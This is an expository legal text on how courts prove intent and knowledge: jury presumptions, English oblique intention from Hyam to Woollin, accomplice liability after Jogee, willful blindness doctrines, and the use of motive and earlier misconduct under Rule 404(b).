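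*Connecticut v. Johnson* (1983) shows how a conclusive presumption can keep a jury from weighing evidence about intent. Lindsay Johnson had thrown a woman off a bridge, and the judge at his trial for attempted murder told jurors that the law conclusively presumed he intended the natural and necessary consequences of his act. Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court compared this to ordering the jury to find intent. Jurors who obeyed would have had no reason to consider the woman's testimony that Johnson had promised to leave her near a telephone. That testimony may not have been strong evidence in his favor, but the jury should have decided how much weight to give it. The four justices thought such an error could hardly ever be harmless. In *Rose v. Clark* (1986), however, a majority of the Court held that an appeal court can uphold a conviction despite such an error if it is satisfied beyond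 a reasonable doubt that the error made no difference.

A jury instruction to presume intent can be unconstitutional even if it says the presumption is rebuttable. In *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), Raymond Franklin had escaped from custody at a dentist's office with a guard's pistol. He went to a nearby house and demanded the owner's car keys. The owner slammed the door, and a shot from Franklin's gun went through it and killed him. Franklin said the slam had made him fire by accident. The judge told jurors to presume that a person of sound mind intends the natural and probable consequences of his acts, but added that the presumption "may be rebutted". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was unconstitutional because a juror could reasonably think that Franklin had to prove he did not mean to kill.

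A permissive inference, which jurors are free to reject, is allowed because the prosecution keeps the burden of proof. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police had stopped a car carrying three men and a sixteen-year-old girl and seen two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. A New York statute made a gun's presence in a car presumptive evidence that everyone inside possessed it. The trial judge told jurors they could ignore the presumption even if the defendants offered no evidence against it. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Because the jurors could acquit if the rest of the evidence left them in doubt, the justices asked only whether the inference was rational on the facts of that case.

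Because the prosecution had other evidence, the presence of the guns only had to make possession more likely than not. If the prosecution had relied on the presumption alone, the guns' presence would have had to prove possession beyond a reasonable doubt. The jury acquitted all four defendants of possessing a machine gun and heroin found in the trunk, which suggests that it did not think everything in the car must belong to everyone in it.

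An American judge may tell jurors that they can infer an intention to kill from a shot fired at someone's chest, provided the judge makes clear that they don't have to. This requirement protects defendants only if jurors understand that they have a choice. Even a correctly worded instruction may give the inference extra weight, because it comes from the judge rather than the prosecutor.

### Is it enough to foresee a result without wanting it?

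Section 8 set out how English jurors should decide what a defendant had foreseen. It did not settle whether foresight was enough for a murder conviction if the defendant had a different aim.

In *Hyam v DPP* (1975), Pearl Hyam set fire to the house of a woman she saw as a rival in love, killing the woman's children. The House of Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority gave a different test. One thought it enough that she had foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable. Another thought it enough that she had foreseen it as probable, and the third that she had foreseen a serious risk of it. Under the broadest of these tests, there is little difference between intention and recklessness.

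The Lords narrowed the test in *R v Moloney* (1985). Alistair Moloney had shot his stepfather during a drunken contest to see who could load and draw a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge said that judges should usually leave "intention" unexplained. In the rare cases that needed more explanation, judges should ask jurors whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. This test was flawed because a natural consequence need not be likely. A broken leg is a natural consequence of skiing, for example, though most skiers don't break one.

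Lord Bridge's two questions caused trouble within a year. Two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto the road where a taxi was taking another miner to work, and the block killed the driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. A jury convicted them of murder after hearing the two questions. In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), the Lords held that the questions were misleading because they left out probability. Lord Scarman explained that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it and, if so, that he intended it. This is sound reasoning about evidence, but it gives a judge no answer if jurors ask how probable the result has to be.

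The Court of Appeal set out a model direction for juries in *R v Nedrick* (1986), where a man had poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. Under this direction, jurors may not infer intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realized this. They may not infer it if the defendant should have realized this but did not. A person who deliberately avoids finding out raises the separate problem of willful blindness.

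Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill his son or cause him serious injury. The trial judge gave the *Nedrick* direction, but the next day told jurors that they could find intention if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn reasoned that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. He approved the *Nedrick* direction but changed "infer" to "find".

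#### The bomb on the aircraft

The usual example of oblique intention is a man who puts insured cargo on an aircraft with a time bomb to collect the insurance money. If the crew all parachuted to safety, he would still get his money, so killing them is not his purpose. But he knows that a bomb exploding in mid-flight will almost certainly kill them. Under *Woollin*, a jury can therefore find that he intended their deaths.

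Now suppose that the timer works only half the time, and that he knows it. The deaths are no longer virtually certain when he plants the bomb, because there is about a 50% chance that nothing will happen. Read literally, the direction would prevent a jury from finding that he intended to kill, although his attitude to the crew has not changed. One solution is to ask whether the deaths are virtually certain if his plan succeeds:

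$$P(\text{deaths})\approx 0.5 \qquad P(\text{deaths, if the bomb destroys the cargo})\approx 1$$

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, used a condition of this kind in a 1993 draft bill. This condition seems the better test, because an unreliable timer reduces the danger to the crew but gives the man no reason to think he can destroy the cargo without killing them.

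A terrorist whose bomb kills a bomb disposal officer is harder to convict of murder because, as Lord Steyn accepted, the terrorist might not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. The condition about success might not support a conviction either, since a plan to destroy an empty building can succeed without killing anyone. Lord Steyn thought manslaughter was an adequate alternative because a judge can impose a life sentence for it.

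#### Are jurors entitled or obliged to find intention?

Under the *Woollin* direction, jurors are "not entitled to find" intention unless the defendant foresaw that the result was virtually certain. If he did, must they find that he intended it?

In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants had robbed an eighteen-year-old student, Jonathan Coles, and thrown him off a bridge into a river, where he drowned. He had told them that he could not swim. The trial judge told jurors that they must find an intention to kill if drowning was virtually certain and the defendants had appreciated this. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong, because *Woollin* had laid down a rule of evidence, not a definition of intention. It upheld the murder convictions anyway, remarking that the two differed very little once jurors found that the defendants had foreseen death as virtually certain.

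Lord Bridge's judgment in *Moloney* supports this view, since he said that foresight belonged to the law of evidence. The wording of the direction also supports it, because it specifies when jurors may not find intention but never when they must. On the other side, Lord Steyn wrote in *Woollin* that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". His change from "infer" to "find" also makes more sense if foresight is itself a kind of intention, because to infer is to move from one fact to another. In the aircraft case, jurors already know that the bomber wanted the money, did not want the crew to die and knew that they would. They have no further fact about his mind to infer, and the only remaining question is whether the law should define this state of mind as intention.

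Unusual cases provide the best reason for leaving jurors a choice. A father trapped at the top of a burning house might drop his baby out of the window because it is the child's only chance of survival. He knows that the fall will almost certainly cause serious injury, and the baby dies. If foresight of a virtual certainty is intention by definition, he has the mental state for murder and would need a separate defense. Jurors who have a choice can decline to find that he intended to injure his child.

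But the direction doesn't tell jurors when to decline. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) reports this criticism from the legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth. In 2006 the Commission had defended the jury's discretion as "the price of avoiding complexity". Tadros would have defined intention narrowly and listed other mental states that also suffice for murder. The Model Penal Code does much the same by treating both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. This approach seems clearer, because jurors could truthfully say that the bomber did not aim to kill anyone and still convict him of murder. The father would need a defense, but the law could state openly what excuses him.

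### Foresight of what someone else might do

Between 1985 and 2016, English law required a less culpable state of mind for some accomplices to murder than for the killer. If two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another, his companion was also guilty of the further crime if he had foreseen that it might happen and carried on with the original plan, even if he did not intend it. An accomplice could therefore be guilty of murder if he foresaw that the killer might act with the necessary intent, whereas the killer had to have that intent himself.

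The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) abolished this rule. Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi had gone to a woman's house after drinking and taking drugs. Hirsi stabbed a man with a kitchen knife while Jogee was outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. The trial judge told jurors that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged Hirsi and realized that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

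The Supreme Court held that earlier courts had been wrong to equate foresight with an intention to assist, when it was only evidence of that intention. It connected this error with section 8, because the old accomplice rule had also let prosecutors prove foresight without proving intent. The court set aside Jogee's murder conviction, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter at a retrial later in 2016.

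Foresight can still be strong evidence of intent. Bank robbers who carry guns may hope that nobody resists, but jurors could well conclude that they all intended to use the guns if somebody did. The UK Supreme Court called this a conditional intention. By contrast, a burglar who knows that his partner has a violent temper might make him promise to run if anyone wakes up. He foresees violence too, but he has tried to keep it out of the plan.

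Some critics doubt that *Jogee* will change verdicts as much as it changed the rule. The Law Commission describes Beatrice Krebs's warning that letting jurors infer intention from a person's presence and foresight risks bringing the old law back. David Ormerod and Karl Laird worry that jurors will infer intention from a "middling" degree of foresight. That inference can be legitimate even though *Woollin* requires virtual certainty. In a case like *Woollin*, jurors accept that the defendant did not aim at the injury and are asking whether foresight alone can make it intentional. With an accomplice, they may be asking whether he was in favor of the violence, and a lesser degree of foresight can help to show that he was. But *Jogee* does not specify how much weight jurors should give that foresight.

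(The American accomplice rule called "natural and probable consequences" is a different doctrine, under which a person who helps with one crime can, in some states, be guilty of another that foreseeably follows, whether or not he intended it.)

### The 2026 homicide consultation

In June 2026 the Law Commission published proposals on homicide. At present, someone who kills intending only serious injury commits the same crime as someone who intends to kill, and a life sentence is mandatory for both. The proposals, summarized in the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences*, would divide murder in two. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder and keep the mandatory life sentence. Killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, for which a life sentence would be possible but not required. The consultation closed on September 30, and the final report is expected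 in 2028, according to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026).

The summary proposes no definition of intention, but the Commission recommended one in 2006 as part of homicide reforms that the government declined to adopt. Under that definition, a person would intend a result if he acted in order to bring it about, and jurors could also find intention if he thought the result was virtually certain. Unlike the *Woollin* direction, it did not require that the result really was virtually certain, which makes sense if the legal question is what was in the defendant's mind.

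Dividing murder into two degrees would make the definition of intention more important. A man who throws a child knowing that serious injury is virtually certain, but not expecting death, could be guilty only of second-degree murder. The aircraft bomber expects the crew to die. If his foresight counts as an intention to kill, he is guilty of first-degree murder and must receive a life sentence. But if the rule in *Matthews and Alleyne* still applied, two juries that made identical findings about what he wanted and knew could reach different verdicts on first-degree murder.

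## Can someone who avoided learning the truth be treated as knowing it?

Drug couriers caught at a border can seldom deny driving the car, so they deny knowing what was in it. United States federal law makes it a crime to import drugs "knowingly", and a driver who really had no idea, known informally as a "blind mule", is not guilty of it. Prosecutors can try to prove that the driver knew. They can also argue that he was unaware only because he deliberately avoided finding out.

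Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to a U.S. border post in August 2020. When an officer tried to roll down a rear window, he heard a crunch inside the door. Officers found 56 packages of methamphetamine in the door panels and under the trunk carpet, weighing just over 54 pounds and worth an estimated $368,550. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024), Diaz said the car was her boyfriend's, although she had seen him three times at most and did not know his phone number or where he lived. She said one of the two phones in the car came from a friend, whom she would "rather not" identify.

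Prosecutors usually prove knowledge from facts like these, and each inference relies on a generalization about couriers. The value of the load matters because traffickers have good reason not to entrust valuable drugs to someone who doesn't know about them and might lend out the car. Being alone in the car matters because a driver usually controls what is in it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a jury infer that a man knew about the marijuana in a truck because he was its driver and only occupant. A fee far above the normal price of driving suggests payment for taking a risk, and an unexplained detour may suggest a meeting. Nervousness is weaker evidence, since many innocent drivers become nervous when officers search their car.

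### What most couriers know

At Diaz's trial, the prosecution also called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had not worked on her case, as an expert on drug trafficking. He testified that in most circumstances the driver knows about the drugs. He explained that a trafficking organization that used an unknowing driver could not be sure where the drugs would end up, and would have to get them back out of the car undetected. Under cross-examination, he accepted that traffickers sometimes use unknowing couriers. The jury convicted Diaz.

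Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that the crime requires. Congress added the rule after opposing experts contradicted each other about John Hinckley's sanity at his trial for shooting President Reagan. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that Flood had not broken the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that an opinion about all couriers would include Diaz, whereas an opinion about most couriers leaves the jury to decide whether she is like the majority. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that defendants can use the same kind of evidence. Diaz had called a car mechanic, who testified that a driver would have had no way of knowing about the drugs.

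Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in dissent that an expert could not have testified that Diaz herself "most likely knew". He saw no real difference between that and testifying that most people in her position know, and he asked what the Court would do with an expert who said that 99% of them know. Government agents used to testify that *all* couriers know, until the government met too many who did not. Gorsuch also thought the testimony might be circular, because each conviction it helps secure becomes part of the experience the next agent relies on. Bloomberg Tax's *Expert Testimony Ruling Expands Evidence Options for Both Sides* (2024) concluded that the decision had effectively nullified the rule.

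Flood's generalization, like the bus company's share of the traffic, would be the same whether or not Diaz knew. It may also describe the wrong group. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 couriers know about the drugs, and 80 of those 90 plead guilty. If the ten who do not know all insist on a trial, juries see 20 couriers, half of them innocent. "Most couriers know" could therefore be true of couriers in general and still be a poor guide to those who go to trial.

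One argument for the Court's decision is that jurors probably already believe something like Flood's generalization, and a defense lawyer can cross-examine an expert about it but can't cross-examine the jurors. The prosecution hardly needed his testimony, though, given the holes in Diaz's story. Before her sentencing, she confessed that she had made up the boyfriend, had smuggled drugs before and had volunteered for this trip. The jury was right about Diaz, but one correct verdict is little evidence of how often such testimony misleads jurors.

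### Choosing not to look

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit considered a courier who may not have known he was carrying marijuana. Jewell and a friend met a stranger called Ray in a Tijuana bar. Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

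According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed that the people at the border would find nothing either. He testified that he had noticed a "void" in the trunk but did not know what it was, and he did not investigate it.

The jury could have decided that Jewell was lying and had known about the marijuana all along. The trial judge also told jurors they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of it, provided his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. Judge Browning wrote for the majority that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable. He also argued that people ordinarily "know"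 things they are less than certain of, so being aware that something is highly probable can count as knowing it.

Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented, giving the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The instruction did not mention probability or protect a driver who actually believed that the car contained no drugs.

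Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which covers both points. Under it, a person knows that a fact exists if he is "aware of a high probability" that it does, unless he actually believes that it does not. The section applies only to existing facts, such as drugs in a trunk, not to future results, such as a death. Its drafters had willful blindness in mind, but the section does not require that the person avoided learning the truth.

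The U.S. Supreme Court set out its own test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a French company's deep fryer and supplied the copies to an American firm. SEB, the French company, had to show that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging infringement of a patent. Justice Samuel Alito held that willful blindness would be enough, and that it has two requirements:

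1. **Belief:** the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought the fryer's technology valuable enough to copy, so it had good reason to expect a patent.
2. **Avoidance:** the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. Alito could not see what motive it had for this except to be able to deny knowledge later.

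Both requirements concern what the defendant actually thought and did, and together they set a higher standard than recklessness or negligence. Alito rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, because it allowed too low a probability and required no active effort to stay ignorant.

Canadian law requires suspicion rather than a high probability that the fact is true. In *R v. Briscoe* (2010), Michael Briscoe had driven a group to a golf course, where some of them raped and murdered a thirteen-year-old girl. The trial judge acquitted Briscoe because he had not known what the others intended. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that he should have a new trial because the judge had not considered willful blindness. Briscoe had told the police that he suspected something would happen and did not want to see it. Under the Court's test, the law treats a person as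 knowing a fact if he suspects it strongly enough to see the need to inquire but deliberately chooses not to.

An earlier Canadian case, *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), departs further from the Model Penal Code. John Sansregret broke into his former partner's home and threatened her. Out of fear, she pretended to be reconciled and had sex with him. He had done much the same a few weeks before and knew she had complained of rape. The trial judge found that he honestly believed she consented. The Supreme Court held that this belief was no defense, because he had kept it only by blinding himself to the obvious.

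### One courier under four tests

Suppose a stranger pays a man $100 to drive a car across a border, and the car has drugs in a hidden compartment. The table shows whether each test would treat him as knowing about the drugs.

| What the courier thought and did | *Jewell* instruction | Model Penal Code | *Global-Tech* | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought drugs 90% likely and told the stranger not to say what was in the car | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
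| Thought drugs 90% likely, asked, got no answer and could not find the compartment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Knew that one of three identical cars had drugs in it, and declined an offer to look inside his | Disputed | No | No | Probably |
| Strongly suspected drugs, declined to look, then convinced himself that the car was clean | Disputed | No | Probably not | Yes |

The *Jewell* instruction is disputed in the last two cases because the judges read it differently. The majority thought ignorance could be "solely and entirely" deliberate only if the driver knew facts that made the presence of drugs almost certain. Kennedy thought jurors might not take those words to require such knowledge.

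The three cars adapt an example from Husak and Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994). In it, a foreigner offers two American tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home and tells them they do not need to know what is inside. He then offers them two suitcases and assures them that one is empty. Husak and Callender argue that anyone who would have convicted a tourist for taking the single suitcase would probably still convict if the chance of carrying a full one fell to one in two, or to one in three with three tourists. That inference seems hasty, because a tourist who takes one of a hundred suitcases, 99 of them empty, runs only a small risk even if he refuses to look inside. Husak and Callender accept that there must be some lower limit, and taking a serious but less than probable risk is ordinarily only recklessness.

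The second row exposes the opposite difficulty. The legal philosopher Alex Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines someone who thinks it 60% likely that a suitcase contains drugs, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant. Sarch thinks the Code would treat him as knowing, when he is only reckless. (Whether 60% is a "high" probability is open to doubt, and the Code gives no figure.)

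The first two couriers in the table have the same belief and carry the same drugs. Under *Global-Tech*, though, only the one who refused to hear the answer is willfully blind. A jury might still convict the other if it decides that 90% confidence amounts to actual knowledge. Treating the two differently makes sense only if avoiding the truth makes a person more culpable or is evidence of what he already knew.

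### Is it as bad as knowing?

The usual justification for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that the two are equally culpable. Sarch imagines a car company's chief executive who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, but he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention it again. If ignorance were always an excuse, executives and traffickers could profit from crimes and escape liability by arranging not to hear about them.

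If two people commit the same act in the same circumstances, one knowing the incriminating fact and the other willfully ignorant of it, the second is supposed to be at least as culpable as the first. Husak and Callender reply that courts assert this far more often than they defend it. The one explicit defense they found was that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. That shows that the willfully ignorant are culpable, but not that they are as culpable as those who know, because dishonest people are not all equally culpable.

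They also suspect that many willfully ignorant defendants are less culpable than those who know, because the typical one is a courier with a minor role, while the organizers can hardly avoid knowing. This objection is weaker, because the proper comparison is between a courier who avoids finding out and one who knows, and both have the same minor role.

Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, gave a better counterexample when he dissented again in *Global-Tech* in 2011. A defense lawyer who knowingly arranges for a client to lie under oath seems worse than one who avoids learning whether the client's testimony is true. The second lawyer may have a respectable reason for not asking, since clients are entitled to a defense.

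Sarch also rejects the unrestricted claim. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he bases a narrower version on a duty to investigate reasonably. According to Webster's summary in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*, a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as one who knows, other things being equal, if her breach of a duty to inform herself is culpable enough. The car executive had that duty, had the means to fulfill it, and had no good excuse for failing to do so.

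*United States v. Heredia* (2007) shows why the restriction matters. Carmen Heredia said she began to suspect there were drugs in her aunt's car only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over and look. If that was true, her failure to investigate was at most a slight breach of duty. The Ninth Circuit upheld her conviction. According to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, the trial judge could have told jurors to consider her safety but did not have to. The commentary also says the prosecution need not prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense. Some other federal appeals courts do require that motive. Husak and Callender include it in their definition, but Sarch rejects it.

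Husak and Callender also argue that even if avoiding the truth were always as blameworthy as knowing it, a court should not accept it in place of knowledge when a statute requires knowledge. Many people think that someone who shoots at a victim and misses is as culpable as someone who hits, but no court may convict the one who missed of murder. Sarch answers that legislatures can write the substitution into the statute where courts' other arguments fall short. He would justify it only where the defendant's culpability matches, in both type and degree, the culpability that the crime was meant to address. This answers the objection for states that enact such a rule, but the objection is harder to answer for courts that created the doctrine themselves.

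### Evidence of knowledge, or a substitute for it?

Some of this dispute disappears if courts use avoidance only as evidence of actual knowledge. A man may refuse to look in a suitcase because he already knows what he would find. Kennedy argued in *Global-Tech* that facts supporting willful blindness often help to prove actual knowledge, and that the Court therefore had no need to create a substitute for it. The House of Lords took a similar view in *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), which *Knowledge by Any Other Name* identifies as the leading English authority. The Lords said that a court may infer knowledge from evidence that a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious.

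Avoiding the truth is limited evidence of knowing it. Husak and Callender compare two men who have each found a diamond and have equally good but inconclusive reasons to think it real. The first man cannot test his stone, while the second has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but chooses not to try. The second man still knows no more about his stone than the first does.

A jury could treat a defendant's choice not to check as evidence of what he believed. People with no suspicions rarely turn down an easy check, so refusing one is good evidence of suspicion. It is much weaker evidence of certainty, because someone who is already sure what is in a suitcase has nothing to avoid finding out.

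The two uses lead to different verdicts when jurors conclude that a courier strongly suspected he was carrying drugs but did not know. They must acquit him if avoidance is only evidence of knowledge, but may convict him if willful blindness is a substitute for it. The majority in *Jewell* wanted jurors to be able to convict. It reasoned that many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no positive knowledge of the load, and that without the doctrine a jury would convict them only by mistake or by ignoring the law. *Briscoe* also treats willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge.

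### Ostrich instructions

American lawyers call a jury direction on willful blindness an "ostrich instruction", after the bird that supposedly buries its head in the sand. Critics worry that jurors will take it as permission to convict anyone who should have looked. At trial, Jewell's lawyer objected that jurors could convict Jewell for not checking the car thoroughly enough.

Courts have responded by tightening the wording of the jury instruction. The Ninth Circuit's current version requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed that there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Before giving the instruction, a judge must also decide whether a jury could rationally find willful blindness after rejecting the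 prosecution's evidence of actual knowledge.

These safeguards work only if jurors can apply the distinctions. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen et al., 2011) found in experiments that people had particular trouble telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct, a distinction close to the one jurors must draw under an ostrich instruction. The experiments did not test the instruction itself, so they make the critics' worry plausible but do not show how often jurors convict for carelessness.

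*Global-Tech* gives some reason for concern, because its jury had not heard the two requirements that the Supreme Court announced. Kennedy described the jury instruction as "knew or should have known", which is a test of negligence. The Court nevertheless upheld the verdict, because Pentalpha had not challenged the instruction in the appeals court and a jury could have found willful blindness on the evidence. It is fair to hold a company to its lawyers' choices, but we don't know whether these jurors thought Pentalpha had avoided learning the truth or merely failed to notice it.

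### A reasonable excuse that nobody believed

A defendant may also argue that the court should ask what a reasonable person could have believed instead of what he believed. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging government health programs, which required the chains to report their "usual and customary" prices. The whistleblowers alleged that the chains reported their higher retail prices, although most customers paid discounted ones. The False Claims Act punishes false claims made "knowingly", which it defines to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

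The chains argued that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that their claims fitted a reasonable reading of it, so it did not matter what they had thought at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the chains had to be judged by what they believed when they submitted the claims, not by a reasonable interpretation that their lawyers thought of later. Justice Thomas compared them to a driver who passes a sign that reads only "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the cars around him are all doing 48, he may know what it means.

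## What do motive and earlier misconduct show about intent?

When an act leaves a defendant's state of mind in doubt, prosecutors often present evidence of what he had to gain and what he had done before. Few offenses besides hate crimes require proof of a motive, but jurors deciding between murder and accident will want to know why he would have killed the victim.

Suppose a farmer reverses a tractor over his brother, kills him and says he didn't look behind him. Most such deaths are accidents, so the jurors put the odds of a deliberate killing at 1 to 20. They then learn that the day before, the brother had decided to sell the farm and evict him. If 30 of every 100 people who kill a brother deliberately in this way had just had a dispute that serious, but only 1 of every 100 who do it by accident had (the numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is 30:

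$$\frac{1}{20}\times 30=1.5$$

The probability of a deliberate killing rises from about 5% to 60%.

A motive that many people share is much weaker evidence of intent. If the farmer merely stood to inherit some money, the same might be true of 60 in 100 deliberate killers and 50 in 100 innocent brothers. The ratio is then 1.2, and the probability barely reaches 6%. Investigators who already suspect someone can also usually find a debt or a grudge in that person's life. The jurors should therefore ask how often innocent people have any motive as strong as the one found, not how often they have that particular motive.

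Failing to find a motive is stronger evidence against intent when the search was more thorough. If a thorough investigation would uncover a serious motive in 80 of 100 deliberate killings and 10 of 100 accidents, finding none is 4.5 times as likely if the death was an accident than if it was deliberate. If the police only questioned two neighbors, finding none is very weak evidence of an accident.

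A motive is also evidence only that someone intended to do what would serve it. The farmer could keep his home only if his brother died or changed his mind. The aircraft bomber, by contrast, wanted the insurance money, which is evidence that he meant to destroy the cargo but not that he wanted the crew dead.

### The ban on arguing from character

Earlier misconduct can give someone a motive for a later crime. If an accountant has been stealing from a client, and the client finds out the day before someone shoots him, the thefts explain why the accountant might have wanted him dead. An American prosecutor may make that argument, but may not use propensity reasoning, which would be to argue that the accountant is a criminal and so probably committed this crime too.

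Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b), whose current wording appears in *2020-2021 Updates to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars evidence of other crimes or wrongs if its purpose is to show that a person has a certain character and acted accordingly. The same evidence may be admissible for another purpose, and the rule's examples include motive, intent, plan, knowledge and absence of mistake. These invented cases show how some of those uses can avoid character:

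| Use | Earlier act | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A courier once hid drugs in the same compartment of the same car | He knew the compartment was there |
| Plan | A man stole a guard's uniform a week before someone in that uniform robbed a bank | The theft was a step in the robbery |
| Absence of mistake | A nurse once gave ten times the proper dose of a drug, and her hospital retrained her | She is less likely to have misjudged the dose this time |

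Judges exclude character evidence because it can prejudice jurors, not because they think it is irrelevant. Justice David Souter explained in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), which FindLaw reprints, that jurors may convict a defendant for crimes that nobody has charged, or convict him despite their doubts because they think a bad person deserves punishment anyway.

### What the judge lets jurors hear

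In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the only real dispute was whether Guy Huddleston knew that the blank videotapes he was selling were stolen. Each tape had cost $4.53 to make, and he offered them for $3 or less in lots of at least 500. The jury also heard that two months before the tape sales, he had sold a shopkeeper 38 new televisions for $28 each. A month after the tape sales, he had tried to sell an undercover FBI agent a truckload of stolen refrigerators and other appliances, worth about $20,000, for $8,000. Huddleston said that all the goods came from one man, Leroy Wesby, who had assured him they were legitimate.

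This argument does not depend on Huddleston's character. An honest salesman who kept getting new goods from the same supplier at absurd prices would also have grown suspicious. (The televisions are better evidence than the appliances, since anything he realized in May cannot show what he knew in April.)

Huddleston objected that nobody had proved the televisions were stolen. The Supreme Court held unanimously that it was enough if a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that they were, even if the trial judge was not persuaded. This low threshold means jurors can hear about an earlier act that may well not have been a crime. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that such evidence can be critical when a state of mind can only be inferred from conduct. He relied on other rules to protect defendants: the evidence must have a proper purpose and be relevant to it, the judge must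 weigh its value against the risk of prejudice, and the defendant can ask for an instruction limiting how jurors use it.

That weighing takes place under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In *Old Chief*, the defendant was charged with assault and with possessing a gun as a felon, and his earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit that he had a conviction of the necessary kind, so that jurors would not learn what it was for, but the prosecution refused. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge should have kept the details out. A judge must compare evidence with the available substitutes, and Old Chief's admission would have proved everything the record could properly prove, without the risk of unfair prejudice.

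This ruling gives little help to a defendant who disputes intent. Souter confined it mainly to questions of legal status, such as whether someone is a felon. He reasoned that jurors expect to hear the whole story, so prosecutors can generally refuse a defendant's offer to concede what he thought or did.

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Nicolas Gomez* (2014) made judges look more closely at the purpose a prosecutor offers for evidence of other misconduct. Federal agents had recorded more than 50 calls between a Chicago cocaine supplier and a Milwaukee dealer known as Güero. The evidence pointed to the house Nicolas Gomez shared with his brother-in-law, and Gomez said the brother-in-law was Güero. To prove identity, which Rule 404(b) allows, the prosecution introduced a small amount of cocaine that agents had found in a pair of pants in Gomez's bedroom 26 days after the conspiracy ended.

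The appeals court held that a prosecutor who names a permitted purpose for the evidence must also explain how the evidence serves it, through reasoning that does not depend on propensity. A little cocaine in Gomez's pants could suggest that he was Güero only if people who have cocaine tend to deal it. The judge should therefore have excluded it, but Gomez's conviction stood because the other evidence was so strong. For example, he had identified his own voice on three of the recordings.

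### Is intent really a separate purpose?

The Seventh Circuit also warned that intent is the permitted purpose most likely to blend with propensity. *Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that this happens constantly, especially in federal drug prosecutions. In one of its examples, a 2015 appeal, judges approved the use of an eight-year-old conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute as proof of "knowledge" and "intent".

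Suppose the police find a man with an amount of cocaine that he might either use or sell, and he has a conviction like that one. Spelled out, the argument about intent is:

1. He intended to sell cocaine eight years ago.
2. He is therefore the kind of person who sells cocaine.
3. So he probably intended to sell this cocaine.

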